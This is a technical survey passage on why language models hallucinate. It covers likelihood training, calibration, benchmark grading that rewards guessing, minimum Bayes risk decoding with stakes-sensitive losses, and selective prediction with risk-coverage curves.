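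The paper's title overstates this result. On those figures, the large model ends at about 28% and the small one at about 72%, so the large model is still much more reliable throughout. The compounding still matters, because once an early guess has been sampled, the model builds on it. Chakrabarti reduced unsupported claims by 35 to 74% by adjusting the token probabilities after a fabrication. The adjustment relied on a stronger model's probabilities, so it doesn't show that the original model could have avoided the errors with its own information. The theorem still holds, since a lower bound allows for other causes of error, but this criticism weakens the idea that gaps in the training data explain most hallucinations.

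None of these bounds weights errors by the harm they cause. A wrong birthday and a wrong dose each count as one error, and OpenAI's preprint lists this among its limitations. Concluding that the harmful errors are the frequent ones would require showing that high-stakes facts are over-represented among the facts that appear once.

### Likely text and true claims

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, but real text contains errors, which are a separate source of conflict between likelihood and truth. Suppose 60% of the passages that answer some question repeat a popular misconception. A model that fits the corpus perfectly will give the misconception a probability of 60%, and any model that gives it less will have a higher loss. More data from the same sources would only bring the model's estimate closer to 60%.

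Differences in wording create a smaller gap between likelihood and truthfulness. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability among them. If the true answer has a total probability of 0.6 spread evenly over ten wordings, each has 0.06. A false answer with only one wording and a probability of 0.1 is then more probable than any single wording of the true answer, even though the true answer is six times as probable overall.

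Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how well calibrated models are when different wordings of the same answer are counted together. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They compared this confidence with accuracy in more than 650 evaluations on mathematics, trivia and hard factual questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly every case, including models with under a billion parameters.

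Their explanation supports training on likelihood. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of the favoured answer whenever the confidence is 70% would reduce the log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They conjecture that training finds all such adjustments when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Consistent with this, base models became badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, which makes the final answer hard to foresee. They were usually underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but many individual samples gave a different one.

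So the probability a model assigns to a meaning can be a good guide to the probability that it is true, at least on questions like these. But a well-calibrated model can still repeat misconceptions, because calibration is an average over a set of questions. A model can be right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence and still be wrong on every one that involves a popular myth, so good average calibration doesn't protect someone who asks about such a myth.

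### Grading that rewards guesses

Later stages of development could add the penalty for errors that pretraining leaves out. They mostly haven't, because accuracy scoring doesn't penalize errors, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader gives no credit for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

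"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give "I don't know" no credit. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a response that contains made-up facts.

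These scores influence which methods developers adopt. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answers twice, and the system abstains if the same model judges the two answers inconsistent. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost a point. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, while one who thinks an error is as bad as a correct answer is good would keep it. The paper also tests stating the penalty in the question.

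*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) points out that the standard training reward for short questions has the same flaw. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), reinforcement learning on such rewards selects against declining to answer across the whole range of training questions.

All of this is true of current practice, but it has nothing to do with training on likelihood. People choose how to grade models, and they can add a penalty for errors without changing pretraining. The premise explains why hallucinations have persisted, but it gives no reason to think they must continue.

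### The case for likelihood

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that fit the data distribution perfectly would give the true probabilities, which work equally well with any loss function. A pharmacist and a quiz player could use the same model and then account for how serious each error would be in their own setting.

In the birthday example, suppose the system keeps the calibrated model, with its 800 known birthdays and 200 unknown ones, but stops sampling answers from it. For an unknown birthday, every date has a probability of 1/365, so abstaining is better than answering if the error penalty is above 1/364. The system therefore abstains on the unknown birthdays and answers the known ones. It makes no errors, although the model's probabilities haven't changed. The earlier falsehoods came from sampling each date in proportion to its probability.

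This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system is no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the corpus, so its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that aligned models should be "poorly calibrated". The calibration a truthful system must lose is the match between how often it produces a statement and how often that statement appears in the corpus. Its estimates of whether each answer is right can still be perfectly calibrated, as the threshold rule requires.

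Post-training moves chat models away from the likelihood objective, so the argument that δ stays small in pretraining no longer applies to them. The loss of calibration described earlier is consistent with this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the two trained with log loss, a base version and one tuned on example answers, were better calibrated than a version tuned on preferences. If likelihood were the main obstacle to truthfulness, moving away from it should have helped more clearly. In practice, it has allowed for abstention but made the probabilities used to decide when to abstain less reliable.

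The defence has two weak points. The first is that a model that fits text perfectly learns the probability that people write a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. For the popular misconception, the model assigns 60% probability to a false claim, and no loss function applied afterwards can correct that.

The other weakness is that no real fit is perfect, and training on log loss doesn't put the remaining error where it does least harm. Suppose a drug combination causes a severe reaction in 3 patients out of 1,000, and a model puts the probability at 1 in 1,000. This mistake raises the average log loss by about 0.0013 nats, roughly the same increase as giving a probability of 52.5% to an event that happens half the time. But if the reaction has a loss of 1,000 and a precaution has a loss of 2, the first mistake leads to the wrong choice, because the true expected loss without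 the precaution is 3 and the model's estimate is 1. Log loss is fairly good at penalising errors in small probabilities compared with other scoring rules. A squared-error score would penalise the harmless mistake about 150 times as heavily as the dangerous one. Still, decisions with very high stakes depend on small probabilities, which a model can get wrong by a large factor with little increase in training loss.

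Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, raise a further problem with relying on a better decision rule. Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. To cut this to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.71. Published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

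They conjecture that models may be unable to separate truth from error well enough to avoid this trade-off. They propose letting a model express its uncertainty, so that it presents a doubtful answer as a hypothesis. This is sensible where the user can check the answer or knows how to treat a hunch, but it helps less with a drug dose that somebody is about to take. They also propose calling only confident errors hallucinations, which lowers the count but leaves a hedged wrong dose just as wrong. But the trade-off they describe comes from the model's limited ability to tell truth from error, and a new training objective would help only if it improved that ability.

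### Weighting the training data by cost

The most direct way to address the complaint about frequency would be to multiply each example's loss by the harm an error would do. The effect depends on whether the weight is assigned to the question or to the answer.

If every text about drug interactions gets a weight of 100, regardless of its content, the target stays the same. In the formula for the average loss, μ(c) grows for those questions, but KL(c) is still lowest where the model matches the data. The model uses more of its capacity on drugs and less on films, which could be well worth doing even though it makes errors about films more likely. The weighting adds no facts, because if no text mentions an interaction, there is nothing to weight.

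If the weight depends on the answer, the target changes, and the loss is lowest when each answer's probability is proportional to its weight times its frequency in the data. Take the lift from earlier, with probabilities of 40% for a capacity of 12, 35% for 10 and 25% for 8, and give the three answers weights of 1, 2 and 4 to favour caution. The trained model would give them 19%, 33% and 48%. Its most likely answer would now be 8, as the safety engineer wanted. But 48% overstates the probability that the lift holds 8 people, which is 25%, and would mislead anybody who needed that probability for another purpose. This is a practical reason to follow Elkan's advice and apply the costs after training.

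Few experiments seem to have weighted training examples by the cost of errors. The closest evidence comes from Miao and Kearns, who repeated examples chosen at random rather than by stakes. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, in one case repeating 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. For T5-Small, the rate of false statements in free generation fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when prompted for specific facts stayed roughly level, whereas in ordinary training it kept improving.

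The benefit depended on when the texts were repeated. In two GPT-2 models, which generate text in the same way as today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%, and doing both had little or no effect. Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model overconfident about some facts, so it less often generates ones it barely knows. They warn that the model may then bring up the repeated facts too often. If the repeated texts were warnings about drugs, the model might give warnings where none apply. Repetition seems to have made the models favor familiar facts, which is useful, but it did not teach them which statements would do harm.

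### What "inherently" can mean

The likelihood objective has no term for harm, so any sensitivity to the stakes has to come from somewhere else. This does not by itself create a conflict with truthfulness. Likelihood can still be useful where errors are costly, just as a thermometer helps someone decide on a coat without measuring the risk of catching cold.

Training on likelihood conflicts with truthfulness if the system's only decision rule is to sample from the model. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts without a pattern, a well-calibrated model then produces falsehoods at a predictable rate. In the birthday example, the loss rises as the falsehoods disappear. The conflict is inherent in that combination of objective and decision rule, but not in the objective alone, since a system could use the same probabilities to decide when to abstain. This conclusion doesn't cover post-trained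 models, because their developers have already changed both the objective and the decision rule. Changing the objective also can't supply a fact that is missing from the data.

Errors in the corpus are a harder case, because a model that fits the corpus better reproduces them more faithfully, and no rule that uses only the model's probabilities can find them. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on the truth of outputs may reduce hallucination even in models that keep making new statements. Correcting corpus errors requires something like this feedback from outside the corpus, whether from people, reliable sources or experiments. A higher confidence threshold can't replace it. If nearly every text repeats the same mistake about a drug, a well-fitted model will assign it a high enough probability to pass a threshold of 0.99.

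## Minimum Bayes risk decoding: choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss

A confidence threshold decides whether to answer or abstain, and it treats all wrong answers alike. The lift example requires a finer rule because some wrong capacities are much more dangerous than others. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the output with the lowest expected loss instead of the most probable one. It can account for the stakes if the loss function does, but most published systems use a loss that only measures how much two texts differ.

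### The rule applied to the lift

For a prompt x, write p(y | x) for the probability the model gives to output y, and loss(a, y) for the cost of answering a if y is right. MBR decoding chooses

a* = argmin_a Σ_y p(y | x) × loss(a, y)

where argmin picks the a that makes the sum smallest. The sum, called the Bayes risk of a, is the expected loss with the model's own possible outputs standing in for the states of the world. Many papers maximise expected utility instead, which comes to the same thing.

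The model assigned probability 0.40 to a lift capacity of 12, 0.35 to 10 and 0.25 to 8. The table compares three losses. Right-or-wrong loss is the 0–1 loss, under which the mode is always best. Absolute error is the number of people by which the answer is off. The third loss adds 10 for each person above the true capacity and 1 for each person below it. Under the third loss, answering 10 has an expected loss of 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.8, because the loss is 2 if the lift holds 12 and 20 if it holds 8.

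| Answer | Right-or-wrong loss | Absolute error | Overstating costs ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | **0.60** | 1.7 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | **1.3** | 5.8 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 2.3 | **2.3** |

The best answer changes from 12 to 10 to 8, although the probabilities stay the same. The ratio of ten to one doesn't have to be exact. If overstating is r times as bad as understating, the best answer is the smallest capacity x for which the true capacity has at least a 1/(1 + r) probability of being x or less. For this lift, that is 12 when r is below 2/3, 10 when r is between 2/3 and 3, and 8 when r is above 3. An engineer who knows only that overstating is several times worse can therefore choose 8.

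Abstention can be included as another candidate with its own loss. Under the third loss, telling people to read the plate on the wall is the best reply if its loss is less than 2.3. When every wrong answer has the same loss, this comparison reduces to the threshold L/(1 + L).

### Estimating the expected loss from samples

A language model can produce too many texts to sum the loss over all of them, so practitioners estimate the expected loss from samples. The usual algorithm has four steps.

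1. Draw N candidate answers from the model.
2. Draw M more answers to the same prompt. These are the pseudo-references, and each takes a turn as the supposedly right answer.
3. Score every candidate against every pseudo-reference with the chosen utility function.
4. Average each candidate's scores and output the candidate with the highest average.

Many systems use a single set of samples as both the candidates and the pseudo-references. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's MBR All the Way Down* why separate sets can work better. The candidates should be good answers, since one of them will be the output. The pseudo-references supply the probabilities, so they should represent the full range of answers the model could give.

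This matters more when the stakes are high. Suppose the pseudo-references for the lift come from sampling that keeps only the top two answers, which removes 8 and leaves 12 at 53% and 10 at 47%. Under the ten-to-one loss, the estimated expected loss is 1.1 for answering 10 and 3.1 for answering 8, so the algorithm chooses 10, whose real expected loss is 5.8. Truncation can improve the candidates, but it may remove from the pseudo-references the outcomes the loss function is meant to guard against.

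The algorithm needs N × M scores, or N² if the same samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses 256 samples, which makes 65,536 scores per prompt. Computing that many is slow if each one requires a neural network. One way to reduce the work is to rank the candidates with a faster metric and apply the slow one only to the top-ranked candidates. Another is to drop a candidate once its running average makes it unlikely to win. If the utility is an inner product of two vectors that represent the texts, a candidate's average score against all the pseudo-references equals its score against their average vector, so each candidate needs one comparison instead of M.

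Making fewer comparisons can lower output quality. Daheim and colleagues combined three language models, with ten outputs from each, to translate German into English. Pooling all 30 outputs took 900 comparisons and scored 29.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation. Comparing outputs only within each model took 300 comparisons and scored 26.5. A single model, with 100 comparisons, averaged 24.6.

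### Why the most probable text is a poor choice

The method is older than neural language models. Goel and Byrne applied it to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne to machine translation in 2004. Engineers usually judge a speech recogniser by how many words it gets wrong, but choosing the most probable transcript minimises the expected number of sentences containing any error. Suppose one transcript has a probability of 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each. The two others differ from each other by one word and from the first by three. Choosing the first gives an expected 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 wrong words. Choosing either of the others gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5, so either is a better choice than the first, although less likely to be entirely correct.

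Neural translation revived interest in the method, because better searches for the most probable translation often made translations worse. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, where "MAP decoding" means searching for the most probable output, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. They compared human translations with plain samples from the models and with beam search output. The samples matched the human translations reasonably well in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search usually produced translations that were too short, and they followed the patterns in the training data less closely than the samples did.

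Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. Depending on the language pair, these covered only 16.4 to 57.8% of the total probability on average, and less on text unlike the training data. When the probability is spread this thinly, the mode is "essentially arbitrary". They conclude that researchers had blamed likelihood training for faults that came at least partly from the decision rule. This conclusion fits the defence of likelihood in the birthday example.

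The most striking of these faults is that the translation a model considers most probable is often the empty string. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) argues that this can happen even when the model has no errors. If translators accidentally left one training sentence in 1,000 blank, and a long sentence has 10,000 equally good translations, a perfect model gives the blank a probability of 0.1% and each good translation just under 0.01%, so the blank is the most probable output.

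MBR decoding avoids the blank output because it favors outputs that are similar to many of the samples. The good translations share many words, so each scores well against most of the samples, while the blank matches about one in 1,000. Similarly, ten wordings of "Paris" can together outweigh a single wording of a wrong answer.

Many users of language models already apply a version of MBR decoding under the name self-consistency, in which a model works through a question several times and the system returns the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't. This helps explain an earlier finding that self-consistency works best when the sampling settings are close to the model's unmodified probabilities, since the votes estimate those probabilities.

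Voting therefore also uses right-or-wrong loss. With enough samples, a vote on the lift returns 12. Voting counts different wordings and lines of reasoning together when they lead to the same answer, which often improves accuracy, but it doesn't account for what happens to the people in the lift if the answer is wrong.

### Consensus in place of stakes

The losses from errors in free text are rarely specified, so researchers usually borrow a utility function from the evaluation of translations and summaries. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, and BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) explicitly states the usual assumption that a measure of similarity between a response and a hypothetical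 correct response captures the user's utility.

Under this assumption, the best answer is the one that most resembles the model's other answers. Ordinary MBR decoding therefore selects for consensus instead of likelihood. It accounts for the harm an error would do only to the extent that the harm happens to be reflected in differences between texts.

For the message about chest pain, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed emergency has a loss of 20. Suppose 18 of 20 sampled replies reassure the user and two advise getting help at once. Each reassuring reply resembles 17 others, so choosing by similarity selects one of them. If the samples are a fair guide to the probabilities, there is a 10% chance of an emergency, and reassurance has an expected loss of 2.0, against 0.9 for a warning. The same samples would therefore lead to a warning if the utility function used these losses instead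 of similarity.

Similarity metrics also have weaknesses. Bertsch and colleagues review work showing that MBR with BLEU favours short sentences, and that MBR with COMET makes more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them. A wrong number in a dose or a deadline can be the most harmful error in a text. MBR also tends to improve a system most on the metric it uses as its utility, so part of a reported gain may come from tailoring the output to that metric. In one translation study that Bertsch and colleagues cite, people preferred different settings from those that produced the best metric score.

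Some metrics cannot represent a loss that is larger for one error than for its reverse. Sakai and colleagues point out that BERTScore gives the same result when the two texts are swapped. A system that uses it therefore cannot penalize saying 12 when the truth is 8 more than saying 8 when the truth is 12. BLEU and COMET scores do depend on the order, but only because one text serves as the reference, and that role does not depend on which mistake is more harmful.

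### Losses built for the task

A better utility can be based on how the answer will be used. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each sampled reply into the kind of object the task needs, such as a label, a set of items or a graph of facts. They then compute the object with the lowest expected loss, which may not match any of the samples.

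For questions with several right answers, the loss is the Hamming loss, which counts the items wrongly included plus the items wrongly left out. The best set contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. Finding it takes one pass through the samples, with no pairwise comparisons. If a third of the samples for "Which oceans border the USA?" name only the Pacific, a third only the Atlantic and a third only the Indian Ocean, no item reaches half, so the best set is empty and the system abstains without a separate rule.

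Tomov and colleagues tested this with 20 samples per question on four models. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the average Hamming loss on questions with several answers was 0.89 with beam search, 0.84 with the best of the sampled replies and 0.73 with the computed set. The loss fell less for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 0.58 with beam search to 0.53 with the computed set. On trivia questions with a single answer, where the method amounts to voting, it did about as well as beam search. The improvement was largest where the samples disagreed.

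The Hamming loss treats an omission and a false inclusion as equally bad, but it can easily be changed to weight them differently. If a false inclusion has loss a and an omission has loss b, then, as with false alarms and missed emergencies, an item belongs in the answer if its probability is at least a/(a + b). On a list of drugs that interact dangerously with a prescription, an omission might be nine times as bad as a false inclusion. The threshold is then 10%, so a drug that appears in 3 of 20 samples goes on the list, whereas the 50% threshold for equal losses would leave it out. The method allows a loss based on harm, and Tomov and colleagues also derive the best set for a family of scores that can weight the two kinds of error differently, but their reported experiments weight them equally.

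Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, get closer to ordinary decision theory. They score each reply against a short list of possible states of the task instead of against other replies:

a* = argmax_a Σ_ω p(ω | x) × u(a, ω)

Here ω is one of the states and u(a, ω) is the utility of reply a in that state. The chest-pain problem fits this form, with two states, emergency and no emergency, and the 20-to-1 losses giving the utility. The method also takes little compute when there are few states. Scoring 64 replies against ten states takes 640 ratings, while comparing the replies with one another takes 4,096.

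Their own experiments measured quality instead of harm. In one, a model tutors a pupil in mathematics, and the states are the teaching strategies that might suit the situation. A small trained classifier estimated the probability of each strategy, and a language model rated how well each reply served it. On a separate reward model's scale, replies averaged 0.858 with ordinary sampling and 0.892 with the new rule, which won 54.3% of direct comparisons. This gain is modest, perhaps because the classifier identified the annotated strategy only 47.3% of the time. In another experiment, on writing reviews of scientific papers, the rule raised the usefulness of one model's suggestions from 1.92 to 2.26 on a four-point scale.

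They also tried a more cautious rule, which assembles a set of plausible states and chooses the reply with the best worst-case score across them. Conformal prediction builds the set so that it should contain the right state at least 95% of the time. In tutoring, this rule did worse than ordinary sampling, with a score of 0.809 and 39.3% of comparisons won. More than half of the sets included strategies such as giving a generic answer or telling the pupil the solution. Replies scored lowest under these strategies, so the rule chose replies that suited them.

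Planning only for the worst case can let a very unlikely outcome determine the answer. In the lift example, suppose the plausible capacities include 4, with a probability of 0.1%. Under the ten-to-one loss, the worst-case rule now answers 4, which has an expected loss of about 6.3. MBR decoding still answers 8, with an expected loss of about 2.3, because it weights even a large loss by its probability.

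A different problem arises when several kinds of reply would be good but a mixture would not. Eikema and colleagues give the example of a customer-service model that should answer a complaint about a router with either repair steps or a draft email requesting a replacement. Standard MBR chose a reply that did a little of both, because it resembled both groups of samples. Such a mixture could be dangerous in medical advice. One large dose a day and three small doses a day may both be safe, but a reply that combines them could recommend three large doses.

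To see how common the problem is, they built 3,000 sets of replies that varied in purpose, emotion or format, with about 350,000 replies in total. With two standard utilities, BERTScore and BLEURT, MBR chose a reply that was the best in its own group in only 36.3% and 48.3% of cases. They tried three remedies: ignoring comparisons between very different replies, giving less weight to replies with a different structure, and applying MBR only within the largest group. On the single-turn questions of MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, the first remedy raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, as judged by another language model. On questions with follow-up turns, it lowered the win rate slightly, from 71.3% to 70.0%.

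These changes make replies more coherent, but they could make MBR less sensitive to the stakes. Keeping only the largest group of chest-pain replies would discard the two warnings before MBR could apply a loss function to them. A stakes-sensitive system would have to use all the samples to choose a group, then pick the best reply within it.

### Consensus across models

Companies have begun to use MBR where errors have serious consequences. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes HUMBR, a system that Meta uses to interpret regulations. HUMBR collects replies from several models and scores each pair by similarity of meaning (a weight of about 0.6) and similarity of wording (about 0.4). It outputs the reply with the highest average score against the others, or abstains if that average is below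 a threshold.

They tested it on eight replies per question, four from each of two models, with abstention switched off. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. They compared it with greedy decoding and with universal self-consistency, in which a language model reads all the replies and picks the most consistent one. The last row shows the result of choosing the reply closest to the reference answer, which no real system could do.

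| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | LegalBench interpretation, balanced accuracy | LegalBench rule application, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 69.5% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Universal self-consistency | 76.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| Closest to the reference | 81.5% | 67.1% | 53.9% |

For the live system, Meta used 16 replies per passage, from four models at four temperatures, and a threshold of 0.8. Two legal experts blindly compared its drafts with ones lawyers had written without AI. When the experts agreed, they preferred HUMBR's draft 30 times and the lawyers' draft 7 times. HUMBR's drafts contradicted the source less often (2.5% against 4.7%) but more often contained statements the source didn't support (25.2% against 12.4%).

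The experts also faulted 28% of the human drafts for missing key sections, compared with 0.8% of HUMBR's. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is partly due to the experts seeing isolated passages, since lawyers define a term once for a whole document. The trial is encouraging evidence that consensus improves legal drafts, but it is small and comes from the company that built the system.

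HUMBR suits high-stakes work because it abstains when the replies disagree, but its utility doesn't account for how serious an error is. The utility compares wording using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Removing "not" from "The company shall not retain the data after 30 days" reverses the meaning but leaves a ROUGE-L score of 0.95, while the faithful paraphrase "Data must be deleted within 30 days" scores 0.35. With HUMBR's weights, the paraphrase would need a similarity of meaning about 0.40 higher than the contradiction's to score higher overall.

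The threshold is also hard to set according to the stakes, because an average similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. A lawyer who thinks an error is nine times as bad as a correct answer is good can't just set the threshold to 0.9. Someone would first have to measure how often replies at each level of similarity are wrong.

Fang and colleagues also estimate how often wrong replies could dominate the vote. With four models, four replies from each, an error rate of 10% and a threshold of 0.7, the probability is about 10⁻⁸ if all errors are independent. It rises to about 10⁻⁴ if replies from the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The second figure still assumes that different models make their errors independently. If all four models share a misconception on one question in 100, the failure rate is at least about 1%, a hundred times higher, and drawing more samples doesn't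 lower it. Models trained on much the same web pages may well share misconceptions.

Majority voting can return a shared misconception more often than a single sample would. If a model gives the misconception a probability of 60% and the truth 40%, a majority vote over 21 samples returns the misconception 83% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98% of the time. Voting improves accuracy when the truth has the majority, which is presumably why consensus still helped on TruthfulQA.

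Disagreement among samples is therefore more informative than agreement. Tomov and colleagues prove that when even the best answer has a high Bayes risk, the true answer must on average be far from the model's samples. But a low Bayes risk doesn't show that an answer is correct, since 20 identical false replies have a Bayes risk of zero. Combining models can expose errors that only one of them makes. Daheim and colleagues found that the benefit grew with the diversity of the models' outputs.

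A loss function that reflects the stakes would help with some misconceptions. If the model gives a misconception 60% probability and the truth 40%, and acting on the misconception is dangerous, the answer with the lowest expected loss may be the truth or an abstention. If the split is 99% to 1%, only a very large difference in losses would change the decision, and the samples may not contain the truth at all.

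### How many samples are enough

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, bound what MBR loses by relying on n samples from a model. Their ideal is the answer with the highest expected utility under the distribution of answers that people would write. The regret is the expected utility lost compared with that ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

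regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2W

where d is the number of dimensions in the vectors that represent the texts. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

The first term shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. More samples don't reduce the last term, because they only give a more accurate estimate of the wrong model's distribution. Even when W is zero, repeating a popular misconception counts as success, because the bound compares the model with what people write.

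The theorem shows why extra samples help less and less, but it is of little use for estimating how many a real system needs. With 768 dimensions, a common size, and δ = 5%, the first two terms add up to more than 1, the largest possible regret, until n reaches about 2,850. The systems described here used between 8 and 256 samples. Ichihara and colleagues ran their simulations with 4 dimensions and say they have not proved that the bound is tight.

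The cases the theorem leaves out are more important when the stakes are high. It assumes that the utility is the inner product of the two texts' vectors. Swapping the texts doesn't change this utility, so the theorem doesn't cover the ten-to-one loss for the lift. Ichihara and colleagues also show that if the scoring function only approximates the true utility, their bound includes an error term that more samples can't remove. A similarity metric used in place of a measure of harm is an extreme case of such an approximation.

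Similar square-root bounds hold for unequal losses when the list of candidates is short, but their sampling error grows with the range of possible losses. If the worst loss is 1,000 times larger, guaranteeing the same absolute accuracy takes a million times as many samples.

An expected loss estimated from a small number of samples can be far off when an outcome is rare and severe. Suppose a drug causes a severe reaction in 1% of patients, with a loss of 1,000, and a precaution against it has a loss of 5. Going without the precaution has an expected loss of 10, so the precaution is worthwhile. But if each run draws 20 samples, no sample includes the reaction in 82% of runs (0.99²⁰ = 0.82), and the estimated loss is 0. In another 17%, exactly one sample includes it, and the estimate is 50. The estimate is right on average, but no single run can give 10, because every estimate is a multiple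 of 50. Seeing a 1% outcome at least once with 95% confidence takes 299 samples, and a 0.1% outcome takes about 3,000.

Wang and Holmes propose checking whether the expected loss a system computes for its answers matches, on average, the loss it actually incurs. If it does, the system is calibrated for that task. The check applies to any utility, so a developer could run it with losses that reflect harm. But if severe outcomes are rare, the developer would need a large set of questions with known answers to detect that the system underestimates them.

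Using a list of states, as Daheim and Gurevych do, may be better than relying on sampling to discover the dangers, because a designer can include the severe reaction explicitly and estimate its probability with a model or classifier. The decision then depends on the accuracy of that small probability, which training on likelihood does little to ensure. Daheim and Gurevych also save effort by scoring replies only against the states in the conformal set, which removed about half of the states in one of their reviewing tests. That set keeps the more probable states, so a 1% possibility would usually be among the first removed. To protect against severe outcomes, the system would have to choose which states to keep based on each state's probability multiplied by its loss.

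## Selective prediction: answering only the questions the system is likely to get right

A developer setting an abstention threshold such as HUMBR's has to know how often the answers that pass it are wrong. Selective prediction addresses this problem by pairing a predictor with a rule for withholding answers and measuring how much accuracy the system gains by withholding them.

### The risk-coverage curve

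Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a system has answered ten questions. Its answers, from most to least confident, are: right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right. Lowering the confidence cut-off lets through one more answer at a time. The last two columns show the total score if a correct answer adds 1 and an error subtracts L.

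| Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 | **4** |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 3 | −5 |
| 60% | 1 | 17% | 4 | −4 |
| 70% | 1 | 14% | **5** | −3 |
| 80% | 2 | 25% | 4 | −12 |
| 90% | 3 | 33% | 3 | −21 |
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 4 | −20 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve doesn't depend on L, so people with different stakes can use the same curve and choose different points on it. With L = 1 it is best to answer seven questions, and with L = 9 it is best to answer four. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Here the AURC is about 0.14. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would give 0.06, and a random one about 0.30.

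The term "risk-coverage trade-off" comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They studied the extreme case in which the system must never make an error, assuming that some rule in a known set fits every case perfectly. The best strategy is then to answer only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. If the set of rules is finite, the share of cases this strategy rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For linear classifiers (the halfspaces in Jiang's results), they found a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors has to reject every case.

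*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to image recognition. Its method lets the user set a tolerable error rate instead of costs, because costs are often hard to state. The paper's example is an autopilot that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver. The algorithm sorts labelled examples by confidence, then searches for the lowest cut-off at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays below the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was right on 93.5% of images when it answered every time. When it was allowed to abstain, the method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 1%, and the network answered for more than 78% of the images.

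### Ranking and calibration

A system that has to answer a fixed share of questions only needs to rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct. Halving every confidence score would change neither the ranking nor the risk-coverage curve. A clinic whose staff can review 30 of every 100 messages can send them the 30 answers with the lowest scores, without knowing how likely an answer with a given score is to be wrong.

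If the loss from an error, L, is the same for every question, a developer can use labelled data to choose how far down the ranking the system should answer. But when L varies between questions, the system has to compare each answer's score with a threshold that depends on L, so a score of 0.9 has to mean a 90% chance of being right.

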